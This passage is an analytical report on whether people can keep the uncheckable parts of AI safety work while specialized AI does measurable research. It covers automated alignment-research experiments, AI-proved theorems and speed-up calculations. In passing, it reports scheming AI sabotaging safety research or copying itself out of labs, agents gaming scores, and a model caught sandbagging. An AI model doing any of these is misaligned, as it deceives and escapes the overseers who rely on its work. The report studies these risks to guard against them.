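# Whether People Can Do the Uncheckable Part of AI Safety Work While Specialized AI Does the Rest

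## The proposed division of work between people and AI

AI alignment is the task of making an AI system act as people intend. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) counts as intent both a user's explicit instructions and their unstated wishes, such as that the answer be true and the system safe. At the time, the company's models still sometimes failed to follow simple instructions, were not always truthful, and gave some biased or toxic answers.

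Researchers worry more about a graver failure, in which a very capable system pursues its own aims against the people who run it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), describes the goal as controlling an AI's motivations well enough to prevent this even where the AI could get away with it. Success with today's systems may not carry over. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), first written for colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, Evan Hubinger calls most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

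AI safety work is broader than alignment research. Besides inventing and testing training methods, it includes monitoring systems in use, securing them against theft and misuse, and judging from all the evidence how likely a new system is to be safe (an overall safety assessment). It also includes strategy and policy decisions, such as whether to release a model, when to slow down, and which rules to ask a government for. AI already does some of this work. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) gives the examples of grading outputs during training, labelling the parts of a neural network, and reading a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating.

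One proposal divides safety work by whether anyone can check the result. Specialized AI would do the checkable work, where a measurement, an experiment or a formal proof can show whether the result is right or wrong. People would keep alignment theory, strategy and policy judgement. This part would be human-led, meaning that people make the deciding judgements even if they use tools.

### Why use specialized AI

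The reason for using AI is the amount of work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith expects that learning to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) safely could take a great deal of difficult research. If AI is speeding up AI development at the same time, that research has to happen fast, and human researchers are slow and scarce.

General AI, which can do a wide range of intellectual work including research on AI itself, would be the obvious source of extra labour, but its own safety is in doubt. Carlsmith uses "scheming" for an AI that covertly works to gain power its makers do not want it to have. A scheming AI could put errors into the safety research it produces, or withhold good research it could do. It could also use its position inside a laboratory to manipulate staff or copy itself outside the laboratory.

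Specialized AI can do only a narrow range of tasks, because its makers built it that way or because it never learned more. A program that can only search for proofs cannot manipulate anyone, and a proof checker will catch its mistakes. The proposal therefore relies on narrow ability to limit the harm a system can do, and on checkable output to limit how far it can mislead people.

Some people prefer specialized AI for broader reasons. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, a chapter of an essay against building AI that replaces people, recommends closing off general AI and superintelligence while continuing to build many other kinds of AI as tools. The essay also warns that being a tool does not make something safe, and compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger.

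In a related argument, OpenAI said in 2022 that alignment research needs only "narrower" systems with human-level ability in the relevant fields, and that these should be easier to align than general ones. But its plan went much further than the division described here. OpenAI hoped to hand AI almost all the thinking that alignment research requires and leave people mainly to review it. It also acknowledged that the least capable model useful for alignment research might already be too dangerous, which would defeat the plan.

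### Drexler's services model

The idea that many limited AI systems could replace a single general one comes largely from Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Writers on AI risk had mostly pictured advanced AI as a single agent that pursues a goal in the world and improves itself. Drexler proposed thinking instead about services, which are tasks that a system performs for a client, either a person or another program.

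His standard example is translation. The system takes in a text, produces a translation, and stops. Wide knowledge of psychology, history or chemistry would make it a better translator, perhaps a superhuman one. But if its developers optimize it for quality and efficiency, it will use its computing power only for translating, since any other use would be wasteful. On this account, the system is safe because its task is limited, even if it knows a great deal. Developers also keep the process of building a system separate from the system they release, so the released version stays fixed and they can test it at length beforehand. General ability belongs to the whole collection of services, including those that build new services.

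Medical research is one example of how the work might be divided. Drexler discusses the worry that a single superintelligent agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap test subjects, since nothing in the goal rules this out. In his alternative, separate systems develop techniques, run experiments and model biological processes. People decide on investment, experiments on living subjects and clinical use, where law and institutional rules mostly require human oversight anyway. He also expects people to keep making strategic decisions, because an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and strategy seldom requires an answer within seconds.

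Drexler distinguishes three kinds of human involvement in research. In participation, people act inside the research process and may delay it. In guidance, they set objectives and assess results, and in monitoring, they watch for danger and step in. He concludes that guidance and monitoring need not slow the research, because they can go on alongside it.

That argument is fairly convincing for the basic AI technology Drexler applies it to, where a new component either performs better or doesn't, but it is much weaker for alignment. If the next experiment depends on what people conclude about the nature of the problem, they are participating in the research, and the work can't continue until they reach a conclusion. Drexler excludes applications with direct effects on the world from his argument and expects many of them to need extensive human involvement.

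He expected human insight to remain necessary "for some time to come" in fundamental innovation and in defining new spaces for automated search, but he saw no research task, including theory, as permanently beyond automation.

In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years* (2023), Drexler wrote that he had envisioned specialized systems providing specialized services, whereas large language models let one general technology translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* makes this difference its main criticism of the 2019 report (CAIS, for "comprehensive AI services", is Drexler's name for the model). Drexler replies that generality makes specialization easier, because developers can adapt a general model to a narrow role through further training and instructions. His *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026) keeps the core of his view,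 holding that structured workflows can steer very capable AI without autonomous agents.

However, giving an AI a narrow role is a weaker safeguard than limiting its abilities. A general model used only to check code still has its other abilities, and Drexler concedes in his 2023 update that language models able to imitate many human characters could readily act out the worst kinds of agent behaviour. This report therefore uses "specialized AI" to mean a system with narrow abilities, which excludes a general model given one narrow task. Drexler would probably find this definition too strict, since he thinks safety comes from the task and from how people organize the systems around it. But anyone who chooses specialized AI to avoid relying on general AI to behave well needs the strict definition.

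### Sorting research by how people judge it

People need a way to tell checkable research from the rest before they can decide what to give to AI. Carlsmith offers one by sorting research into three kinds according to how people evaluate it.

In what he calls "number go up" work, the main question is whether a definite measure improved. Much of the research that makes AI more capable is like this, and a standard measure is how well a model predicts internet text. Some alignment work is also like this. For example, a team might try to reduce how often a model reward hacks, which means cheating to get a high score, such as by tampering with the tests its code is supposed to pass.

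The questions in normal science are looser, such as whether an experiment was good, whether an explanation fits the other data, and what it predicts. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record of answering such questions, which he credits to repeated contact with experiments and to the formal methods of mathematics and logic. He therefore counts mathematics as normal science too. One of his alignment examples is a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained language models further on insecure computer code and found that the models became notably misaligned. Other researchers can quickly repeat the experiment, change the code, and test rival explanations against new results, because the whole experiment runs on computers.

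Some parts of normal science can't be checked. Someone has to notice which result is interesting and choose the next experiment, and no instrument can measure whether the choice was good. But a wrong interpretation usually leads to a wrong prediction eventually, so more experiments can expose it.

People can judge conceptual research only by thinking and arguing about it, because they can't check it against a known answer when they need to. Philosophy and long-range forecasting are typical examples. Conceptual alignment research is research of this kind on making AI act as intended. Carlsmith's examples include the 2019 analysis by Hubinger and colleagues of the risks that arise when training produces a system that is itself an optimizer with its own objective. They also include attempts to define precisely what an agent is, and criticism of alignment methods that nobody can test yet.

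Whether research is "conceptual" in Carlsmith's sense depends on whether its results can be checked, not on how deep it is. His counterexample is Einstein's theory of relativity, an enormous conceptual breakthrough in the ordinary sense, which does not count because physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions. Conversely, combining a dozen ordinary test results into a verdict on whether a model is safe may not take much originality, but it is still partly conceptual because no further test can confirm the verdict before the decision is due. A manager who assigns the creative work to people and the routine work to AI is therefore dividing it by originality when the division should depend on what can be checked.

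Whether work counts as conceptual can also change over time. In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed training AI systems to debate each other while a person judges who is right. This is a form of scalable oversight, which covers methods that help people judge work too difficult for them to judge unaided. Carlsmith lists the early papers on such methods as conceptual work, and notes that researchers have become better able to test these ideas as models have improved. His definition depends on whether the test comes before people have to rely on the answer. The amount of conceptual work in a programme therefore depends partly on its deadlines, because a later deadline may let researchers test ideas they would otherwise have to assess by argument alone.

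Carlsmith worries that people cannot easily tell good conceptual research from bad, and so cannot easily train or trust an AI to do it. He finds current systems decent at philosophy and thinks it unclear whether conceptual work will prove harder to automate. He hopes to automate it eventually, using automated experiments to prepare for it, so he does not recommend keeping it with people.

### Who chooses the measure

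Someone has to choose the metric for the measurable work that looks safest to automate under Carlsmith's scheme. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2026) addresses this choice in *Three types of automated alignment work*, written for the research organization Forethought. He separates empirical research, which designs and runs experiments "for a given notion of what we're aiming for", from conceptual research, which works out what to aim for and how to measure it. His third category is direct alignment work, the engineering that makes a particular system better aligned, such as auditing its training data or supervising it during training.

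Cotton-Barratt groups the design of measures, benchmarks and evaluations with conceptual research. Today the same team usually designs a measure and runs the experiments that use it, all in one project, and he says that designing the measure is often the hardest part. He separates the two because one could easily be automated without the other. An AI agent can find out which training method raises a score long before anyone knows how to check whether the score measures alignment.

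A bad measure does more damage when machines optimize hard for it. Cotton-Barratt describes a situation in which developers are better at designing training that produces aligned systems than at measuring alignment. Optimizing for the best available measure could then produce a worse system than following the developers' best guess about how to train it.

Proofs have the same weak point, because a computer can verify that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but the theorem may still be about the wrong thing. David Demitri Africa, writing on research strategy, argues that AI can help brainstorm formal versions of a safety concern but cannot yet replace human judgement about whether a formal version captures the right concern. The argument is only about that judgement, so AI could still be excellent at the proofs themselves.

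Cotton-Barratt's classification therefore cuts through projects that look entirely experimental. Applied to some typical pieces of work, the division comes out like this:

| Piece of work | How people judge the result | Who does it under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Lowering a model's measured rate of reward hacking | The measured rate | Specialized AI |
| Testing whether training on insecure code changes a model's other behaviour | An experiment that others can repeat | Specialized AI |
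| Proving a theorem about a safety method | A proof check | Specialized AI |
| Deciding what should count as reward hacking | Argument | People |
| Looking for flaws in a method that nobody can test yet | Argument | People |
| Deciding whether a new system is safe enough to release | Argument from mixed evidence | People |

Direct alignment work has no row of its own because it includes both checkable tasks, such as searching training data for a known kind of error, and matters for argument, such as deciding what character the training should give a system.

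### Three conditions for the proposal

**Specialized AI must be able to do the checkable part.** It is not obvious that it can. Running a good alignment experiment means writing code, choosing controls and making sense of odd results, and Cotton-Barratt observes that the abilities required overlap very heavily with those needed to automate AI capabilities research. *OpenAI launches superalignment taskforce*, a commentary on a later OpenAI plan, argues that a human-level automated alignment researcher would already be a general AI and a capabilities researcher. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* also considers it highly unlikely that anyone will build an assistant that is useful for alignment research but not for AI research in general.

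Both objections concern a machine that does a researcher's whole job. Under the proposal, people would choose the questions and the measures, so the objections do not settle whether it would work, but they do show what evidence would count. Experiments with automated alignment researchers (AI agents that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments by themselves) support this condition only if the agents are specialized. If the agents are general models, the experiments show that AI can do the work, but not whether specialized AI can.

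**People must do their part well enough.** They have to give the AI the right targets, notice when a measure no longer tracks what it is supposed to, and recognize an unsafe system before it goes into use. They don't need to settle every question in the philosophy of mind to do this. Carlsmith considers the human record in conceptual fields pretty weak, with disagreements that persist for generations, and alignment researchers disagree even about which existing alignment research is good. He sees more agreement in philosophy about what counts as high-quality work than about the answers, which is some help in organizing such research. Developers can start again after a mistake ruins a training run, but they may get no second attempt after a mistake in the argument that a powerful system is safe.

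**People must finish their part in time.** The developers of general AI set the deadline, and they may not have adopted the proposal. Their task may also be easier. A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* points out that progress in capabilities ultimately shows up in objective measures such as revenue, while people can evaluate alignment only through their own fallible judgement. Carlsmith thinks that if AI labour speeds up capabilities research while safety research still depends on slow, scarce people, those people will probably run out of time. He thinks they could still finish if safety needs only a small amount of human work, or if developers hold back long enough for people to do a large amount.

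## Testing what AI can take over

Anthropic published two experiments in 2026 in which AI agents did alignment research by themselves. In both, the agents worked on a problem where solutions could be scored, so the experiments directly test whether AI can do the checkable part of safety work.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. This is a small-scale version of a problem people may face later, when they have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. The weak model stands in for the people and the strong model for the AI.

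The weak teacher labels a set of examples and gets some of them wrong, and the strong model then trains on those labels. At worst the student ends up no better than its teacher. At best, as Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains, it interprets the weak signals in a useful way and performs as well as it possibly could. "Performance gap recovered" (PGR) measures where the student lands between these extremes:

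PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 75% has recovered 15 of the 20 points, so its PGR is 0.75.

Wen and colleagues used two small open models, with about half a billion and four billion parameters. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies is better. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000 in computing and model fees, or $22 per agent-hour.

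Each agent had its own isolated workspace, a forum for sharing findings with the others, a shared store of code, and a remote server that returned a PGR for any set of predictions. The researchers removed the correct answers from the workspaces. They gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data, then left it to choose its own ideas and design its own experiments. One agent scored each training example by how well the teacher's label fitted the strong model's internal grouping of similar examples, then trained only on the higher-scoring half. This method by itself reached a PGR of 0.75.

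The gap between the agents' score of 0.97 and the two researchers' 0.23 overstates the agents' advantage. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. They also tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and ask for a score as often as they liked. Still, the agents' time was cheap, and most laboratories would pay $18,000 for a result like this if it also held in other settings.

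The results held up in part when the researchers tested two of the agents' methods on mathematics and coding tasks that the agents had not worked on while developing them. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't get good enough judgements from the larger model, since they tried only one simple way of asking for them. They also acknowledge that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents started with. A single failed test of one method isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

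A harder limit is that the researchers could calculate PGR only because they had the correct answers. The agents never saw those answers directly, but they could learn something about them from every score. People supervising an AI more capable than themselves would have no correct answers to score it against. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents can search for methods when a score exists, but much weaker evidence that those methods will work when there is no score. To address this, Anthropic hopes to use weak-to-strong methods that generalize well to train agents to judge vaguer research tasks, but nobody has yet shown that this works. The company also says that it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that most alignment problems are not nearly as neat.

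### Fixing ten measured failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) covered problems closer to the everyday work of alignment teams. It examined ten failures, including sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception, reward hacking, and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's training). Researchers had already built public benchmarks for all ten.

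For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to retrain a small open model so that it failed less often. They began from a shared survey of the literature, which other agents had written, and then repeated the same loop for up to 48 hours:

1. An agent reads the survey and the leaderboard of earlier attempts, searches the web, and picks a method.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method before it has any results.
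3. A separate AI monitor reads the code and rejects methods that use benchmark data or copy a stronger model's behaviour.
4. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate evaluator scores the trained model, and the agent posts the result for the others.

The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the new training closed. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is 40%. If it makes no progress on the third, the geometric mean is zero. This makes it hard to do well by improving on one benchmark and ignoring the rest. The evaluator also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics,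 general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

The agents made progress on all ten failures, and according to Anthropic they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. Chen and colleagues then tested the gains on another benchmark for each failure, which the agents never saw, and the top method beat the original model in all ten cases. The gains held when the researchers applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held in an audit with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. This is a better record than the April methods had. The variety of benchmarks probably helped, because when agents optimized for a single benchmark, the result did not generalize.

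Agents in both experiments sometimes tried to game the score, and the researchers excluded the attempts they caught.

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had published on at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

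But the people had a serious handicap because they could not test and revise their ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability checks and scored above zero. An untested first attempt at training a model often fails. Many of the agents' attempts failed too, but the agents could try again. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which biases it upwards because some attempts scored well by luck. Anthropic's chart for deception makes the gap look larger still. It shows the agents at 85% and the people at 20%, but the 20% is the average of six human proposals. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best of those proposals.

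Chen and colleagues accept that this is not a direct comparison, but they think it supports a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find many promising methods, and people refine those methods. This is close to the proposal examined here, except that the agents are general models.

### What people still supplied

The August study also tested whether agents do better when an experienced researcher gives them an idea to start from. In thirty runs, the agent started from one human idea, which it had to implement faithfully before changing or abandoning it. In another thirty, the agents chose their own direction. Both groups reached similar scores, and giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either.

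In every run, the agents read the same survey of published research written by people, so the experiment does not show that agents can do without human ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on one published technique, in which a model trains on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power-seeking, 95% used preference optimization, a standard method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. An extra human suggestion added very little on these problems, which already have a large literature. The result could be different for a new kind of failure with no literature.

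The April experiment also gives little reason to spend scarce expert time suggesting methods for well-measured problems. Without their assigned starting directions, the agents all quickly settled on similar ideas and did much worse, although they still reached almost three times the human baseline. But those directions were only vague hints meant to get the agents to try different approaches, and an administrator with a list of method families could supply them.

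People had already decided which ten failures mattered, defined each one as a specific behaviour, and built and validated the benchmarks. The agents took all of this as given. The paper's title limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures, a qualification missing from the title of the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. That qualification is important because the failures that worry researchers most are the ones nobody has characterized well. Some have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too rare in weaker models for anyone to bother measuring.

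Chen and colleagues list other limits. They did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks, which commercial models undergo. A method may also have harmed abilities that nobody measured. The agents could try hundreds of ideas only because the training for each took half an hour, so work on other problems may be slower. If a failure appears only when an AI works on its own for days, testing one idea could take days as well.

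In an early attempt at something larger, the team had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data to fix all ten failures together in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version closed 65% of the gap, against 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. The agent needed only about 2,400 training examples. However, it was optimizing for the Petri audit that produced these scores, whereas in the main study Petri was an independent check. The result suggests that the approach can work on commercial models, but it is little evidence of how well aligned the model is in situations the audit doesn't cover.

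Ten failures and one supervision problem are a small sample of safety research, and no broad test of AI on such research exists yet. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, November 2026), a LessWrong post, proposes building one, called AISafetyResearchBench. Smaller benchmarks, such as AuditBench for techniques that audit a model's alignment, cover particular skills. A research manager could use a broad benchmark to decide which tasks to delegate and to which model. It would still cover only tasks that can be scored, and frmsaul points out that some important questions, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, are hard to turn into scored tasks.

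### A theorem that people had already stated

A score can miss many details of an alignment experiment. Scores are much more reliable in mathematics, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof. AI has made the most progress there, and the results give some idea of what it could contribute to alignment theory.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of new mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the best-known open problems in theoretical computer science. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which many variables each take one of *k* values. Each constraint links two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other, as in "*x* minus *y* equals 3", counting in a circle of *k* numbers. If some assignment satisfies every constraint, a computer can easily find it by guessing the value of one variable and working out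 the others, but the problem becomes difficult when no such assignment exists.

The computer scientist Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that it then becomes extremely hard even to tell very good puzzles from very bad ones. More exactly, he conjectured that for any two small positive numbers ε and δ, once *k* is large enough, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where some assignment satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints from puzzles where no assignment satisfies more than a fraction δ. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the conjecture implies that, for a whole range of optimization problems, it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than a standard approximation method.

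The proof took invention as well as long calculation. Proofs in this area usually depend on an error-correcting code, which spreads a possible solution over many symbols so that a checker can test it by reading only a few. Aaronson quotes messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She wrote that the AI had invented a completely new code, built by a strange recursive construction and different from the two codes specialists knew. She also found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. The day after the release, people seemed to have understood almost none of the new proofs. They could still check this one because it came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs.

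The results also took very little human work. Most came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

So the proposal can't justify reserving alignment theory for people by saying that it needs creativity. If somebody can state an alignment problem as a theorem, AI may well prove or refute it with an idea that no specialist would have had. But Khot had formulated the problem 24 years earlier, and the field had spent those years working out why it mattered. Aaronson describes the people now overtaken by AI as those who cared about solving "crisply-stated problems".

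Alignment theory has few such problems. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of "deceptive", for example, so nobody can yet state the theorem that a training method never produces a deceptive system. Even long-established problem statements can be disputed. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid motion that carries a million-dollar prize. Howlett's *Scientific American* article *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* reported that the proof seemed eligible for the prize only through a controversial loophole. The dispute is about which question the prize should have been offered for, so even a flawless proof would not settle it.

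The October results don't test whether AI can choose good statements. They leave people with the task of turning a vague worry into a precise claim. That task may be a small part of the working hours in theory, but the value of the rest of the work depends on it.

### Choosing the next step

Researchers make many judgements that go beyond following instructions but are smaller than choosing a research problem, such as what to try when a result makes no sense. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 Anthropic Institute report on AI that helps to build its successors, describes a test of these judgements.

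The Institute looked at real working sessions from January to March 2026 in which Anthropic researchers used Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments where the researcher took a wrong turn that delayed the work. Various models were shown the session up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It preferred the step from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

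The researcher had gone wrong in every one of these cases, so the figures don't show that the model has better judgement overall. When the Institute ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. As a rough calculation, suppose every decision is like one of these two groups, and *w* is the share that were wrong turns. The model would then beat the researcher in 0.64*w* + 0.20(1 − *w*) of cases, which exceeds one half only if *w* is above 68%.

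The test does suggest a useful way of working, in which a model offers a second opinion and the researcher decides whether to take it. This helps only if people can recognize the better suggestion without knowing the outcome. The judge in the experiment knew the outcome, and it was itself a Claude model, which may favour suggestions like its own.

The rise from 51% to 64% within half a year is the more worrying finding for anyone who wants to reserve research judgement for people permanently. But it concerns only the choice of the next step in an investigation someone has already chosen, and later events can show whether that step was good. Most such decisions are normal science by the definitions used here. The Institute also reports that large gaps remain between Claude and people in choosing goals.

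Claude does better when the goal is fixed. Anthropic regularly asks new models to make a small AI training program run faster without changing its results. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The Institute warns against treating these numbers as real gains in training speed, because they depend on how much room for improvement the original program leaves. They are still a striking comparison between models and people on one measurable task, and the same skill helps to build general AI faster.

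Agents do worse when the whole investigation is open-ended. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on the site Normal Tech, describes "shadow evaluations", in which agents work on the question behind a research paper whose results they can't find online. Experts who spent months on that question then assess the agents' work. R&D World describes what appears to be the same test. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and open access to the web.

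The essay's negative conclusion is based on only two papers. The essay also acknowledges that the experts knew they were reading AI work and may have preferred their own approach, and that the research team's well-known position on self-improving AI could have influenced the study. Stronger models have come out since. But if this was the same test, the model that failed it also powered the agents in the August alignment study. The difference in results most likely comes from the task, since the August agents got a score after every attempt, while those in the shadow evaluations had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer.

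### Whether narrow systems could do this work

Both alignment experiments used general models as agents. The experiments show that AI can do a good deal of checkable safety research, but they don't show whether specialized AI can do the same.

frmsaul mentions that OpenAI caught its GPT-6 Astra model "sandbagging" on safety research, meaning it covertly did worse than it could. To sandbag on safety research in particular, a system has to recognize that it is doing safety research. A program that can only search for proofs can't do that, because it has no information about what the theorem is for.

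Mathematics is the natural place to look for capable narrow systems, because companies have built programs specifically to prove theorems. The Lean project keeps a public leaderboard for translating difficult mathematics into proofs that a computer can check, and a dedicated system, Axiom Prover, leads it with 264 problems solved. The problems usually have known solutions, and the organizers prefer those with a published ordinary proof. The problems test whether a system can make a known argument exact, which is much more useful to a safety team that already has an argument than to a team still looking for one.

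The discoveries have come from general models. In May 2026 OpenAI used a general-purpose reasoning model, not one designed for mathematics, to disprove a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026). The company behind a dedicated prover then translated the result into Lean, as Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover* describes. Having a general model find the argument and a narrow system make it exact would be a sensible division of labour, but general models can also do the translation. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra formalized and verified its Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours.

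Even a dedicated prover may not be strictly specialized. A product that only proves theorems may contain a general language model with broader abilities than the product uses. A buyer who cares about this has to ask what the model can do without the surrounding software.

For proofs, the need for a narrow system is also weaker. A proof checker accepts or rejects an argument regardless of who produced it, so even a scheming general model can't pass off an invalid proof as valid. The model could still withhold a proof or misuse its access to the laboratory, but a team could run it in isolation and take only files for the checker from it. Experiments have no such checker. Their scores can be misleading, and an agent that runs them is harder to isolate because it needs computers, code and usually other models to train. Using a narrow system would therefore add the most safety for experiments,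 but nobody seems to have built one that can run them.

No published experiment appears to show a system with demonstrably narrow abilities coming close to a general agent's score on the same alignment problem. The August benchmarks would suit a fairly simple test of this. A team could build an automated search over training data and training settings, with no ability to converse, browse or write arbitrary programs, and measure how much of the gap it closed in 48 hours.

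There are reasons to expect it to fall well short. During development, Wen and colleagues found that agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of research steps, because they could no longer run a small test first and then change the plan. They also argue against evolutionary search, an automated method that keeps and modifies the ideas that score best. It registers only that an idea failed and may drop it, while a language model can read the training records, find that one setting was wrong, and try again. In the August study, removing the literature survey cut the agents' score on sycophancy from about 29% to 21%. These findings are preliminary, and the last comes from one run under each condition, but they all suggest that the agents do well because they can read widely, write new code and work out why something failed. A system that can do all of that is close to being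 a general AI researcher, which fits Cotton-Barratt's point about overlapping abilities.

Narrow tools can still do useful parts of the job. A classifier can flag a known kind of bad training example, a search program can tune settings, and a prover can complete the routine steps of an argument. A researcher then has to connect these tools, which includes much of what the agents did by themselves in 2026, such as choosing a method and diagnosing a failed run.

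A team setting up such a programme now has to decide whether "specialized" means general models used on narrow tasks or systems with narrow abilities. With general models, it can get something like the results above, but its safety then depends on isolation, monitoring and the models' good behaviour. If it uses only systems with narrow abilities, it keeps the safeguard, but people have to take back a large share of the experimental work.

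## Calculating how far the human steps limit the whole

Whichever kind of AI a team uses, people still do some of the work, and the time they need limits how much faster the whole project can go. Suppose a small study of reward hacking takes a researcher 100 hours. Choosing the question, designing the measure and interpreting the results take 30 of those hours, and under the proposal people keep these steps. Writing code, running experiments and doing the routine analysis take the other 70, and AI can do these instead. The human share of the project, *h*, is therefore 0.3.

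### Amdahl's law

If AI makes the automated steps ten times as fast, their 70 hours shrink to 7. The human steps still take 30, so the study takes 37 hours instead of 100 and goes 2.7 times as fast. More generally, suppose the original project takes one unit of time and AI speeds up the automated steps by a factor *s*. The new project then takes *h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*, which gives

speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

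Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in the 1960s that the parts of a program that must run one step at a time limit how much extra processors can speed it up. However large *s* becomes, the human steps still take *h*, so the speed-up cannot exceed 1/*h*, which is 3.3 for the 100-hour study.

| Human share *h* | Speed-up if *s* = 10 | Speed-up if *s* = 100 | Limit | Time spent on human steps if *s* = 10 |
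|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 | 53% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 91% |

A team that already has good coding agents gains little from better ones unless its human share is very small. In the example, raising *s* from 10 to 100 saves 6.3 hours. Cutting the human steps from 30 hours to 24 would save about as much, and halving them would make the study 4.5 times as fast as the original. Tools that help people choose, measure and interpret are probably a better investment, as long as people still make the deciding judgements.

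The human share is also easy to underestimate. If the researcher has to spend 10 hours checking the agent's code, the study takes 47 hours and goes only 2.1 times as fast. Some of the machine's time may also be fixed. If 20 of the 70 hours go on training runs that no agent can shorten, the study takes 55 hours, although the researcher can work on something else during the runs.

### The Baumol effect

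In the 37-hour version of the study, the human steps take up 81% of the time, up from 30%, even though the researcher does as much thinking as before. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who used it to explain why live performances and other services become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Playing a string quartet takes as many people and minutes as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker produces far more in an hour.

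People on an automated research team will spend most of the week discussing what to measure and what a result means, and very little of it producing results. This will be because the automated work has become faster, though a manager could easily conclude that the people have become slower. Saving time in these discussions is still worthwhile, as long as the thinking stays as good as before, because an hour's delay in interpreting a result took up 1% of the original study's time and takes up nearly 3% of the new one's.

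### When the proportions can change

Amdahl's law assumes that every study needs 30 hours of human work for each 70 hours of the rest. Real researchers have some choice. If experiments become almost free, a team can run all five versions of an experiment where it used to spend a day deciding which one to run. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well this works. Economists usually write it into a formula with constant elasticity:

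output = [*h*·*H*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − *h*)·*A*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

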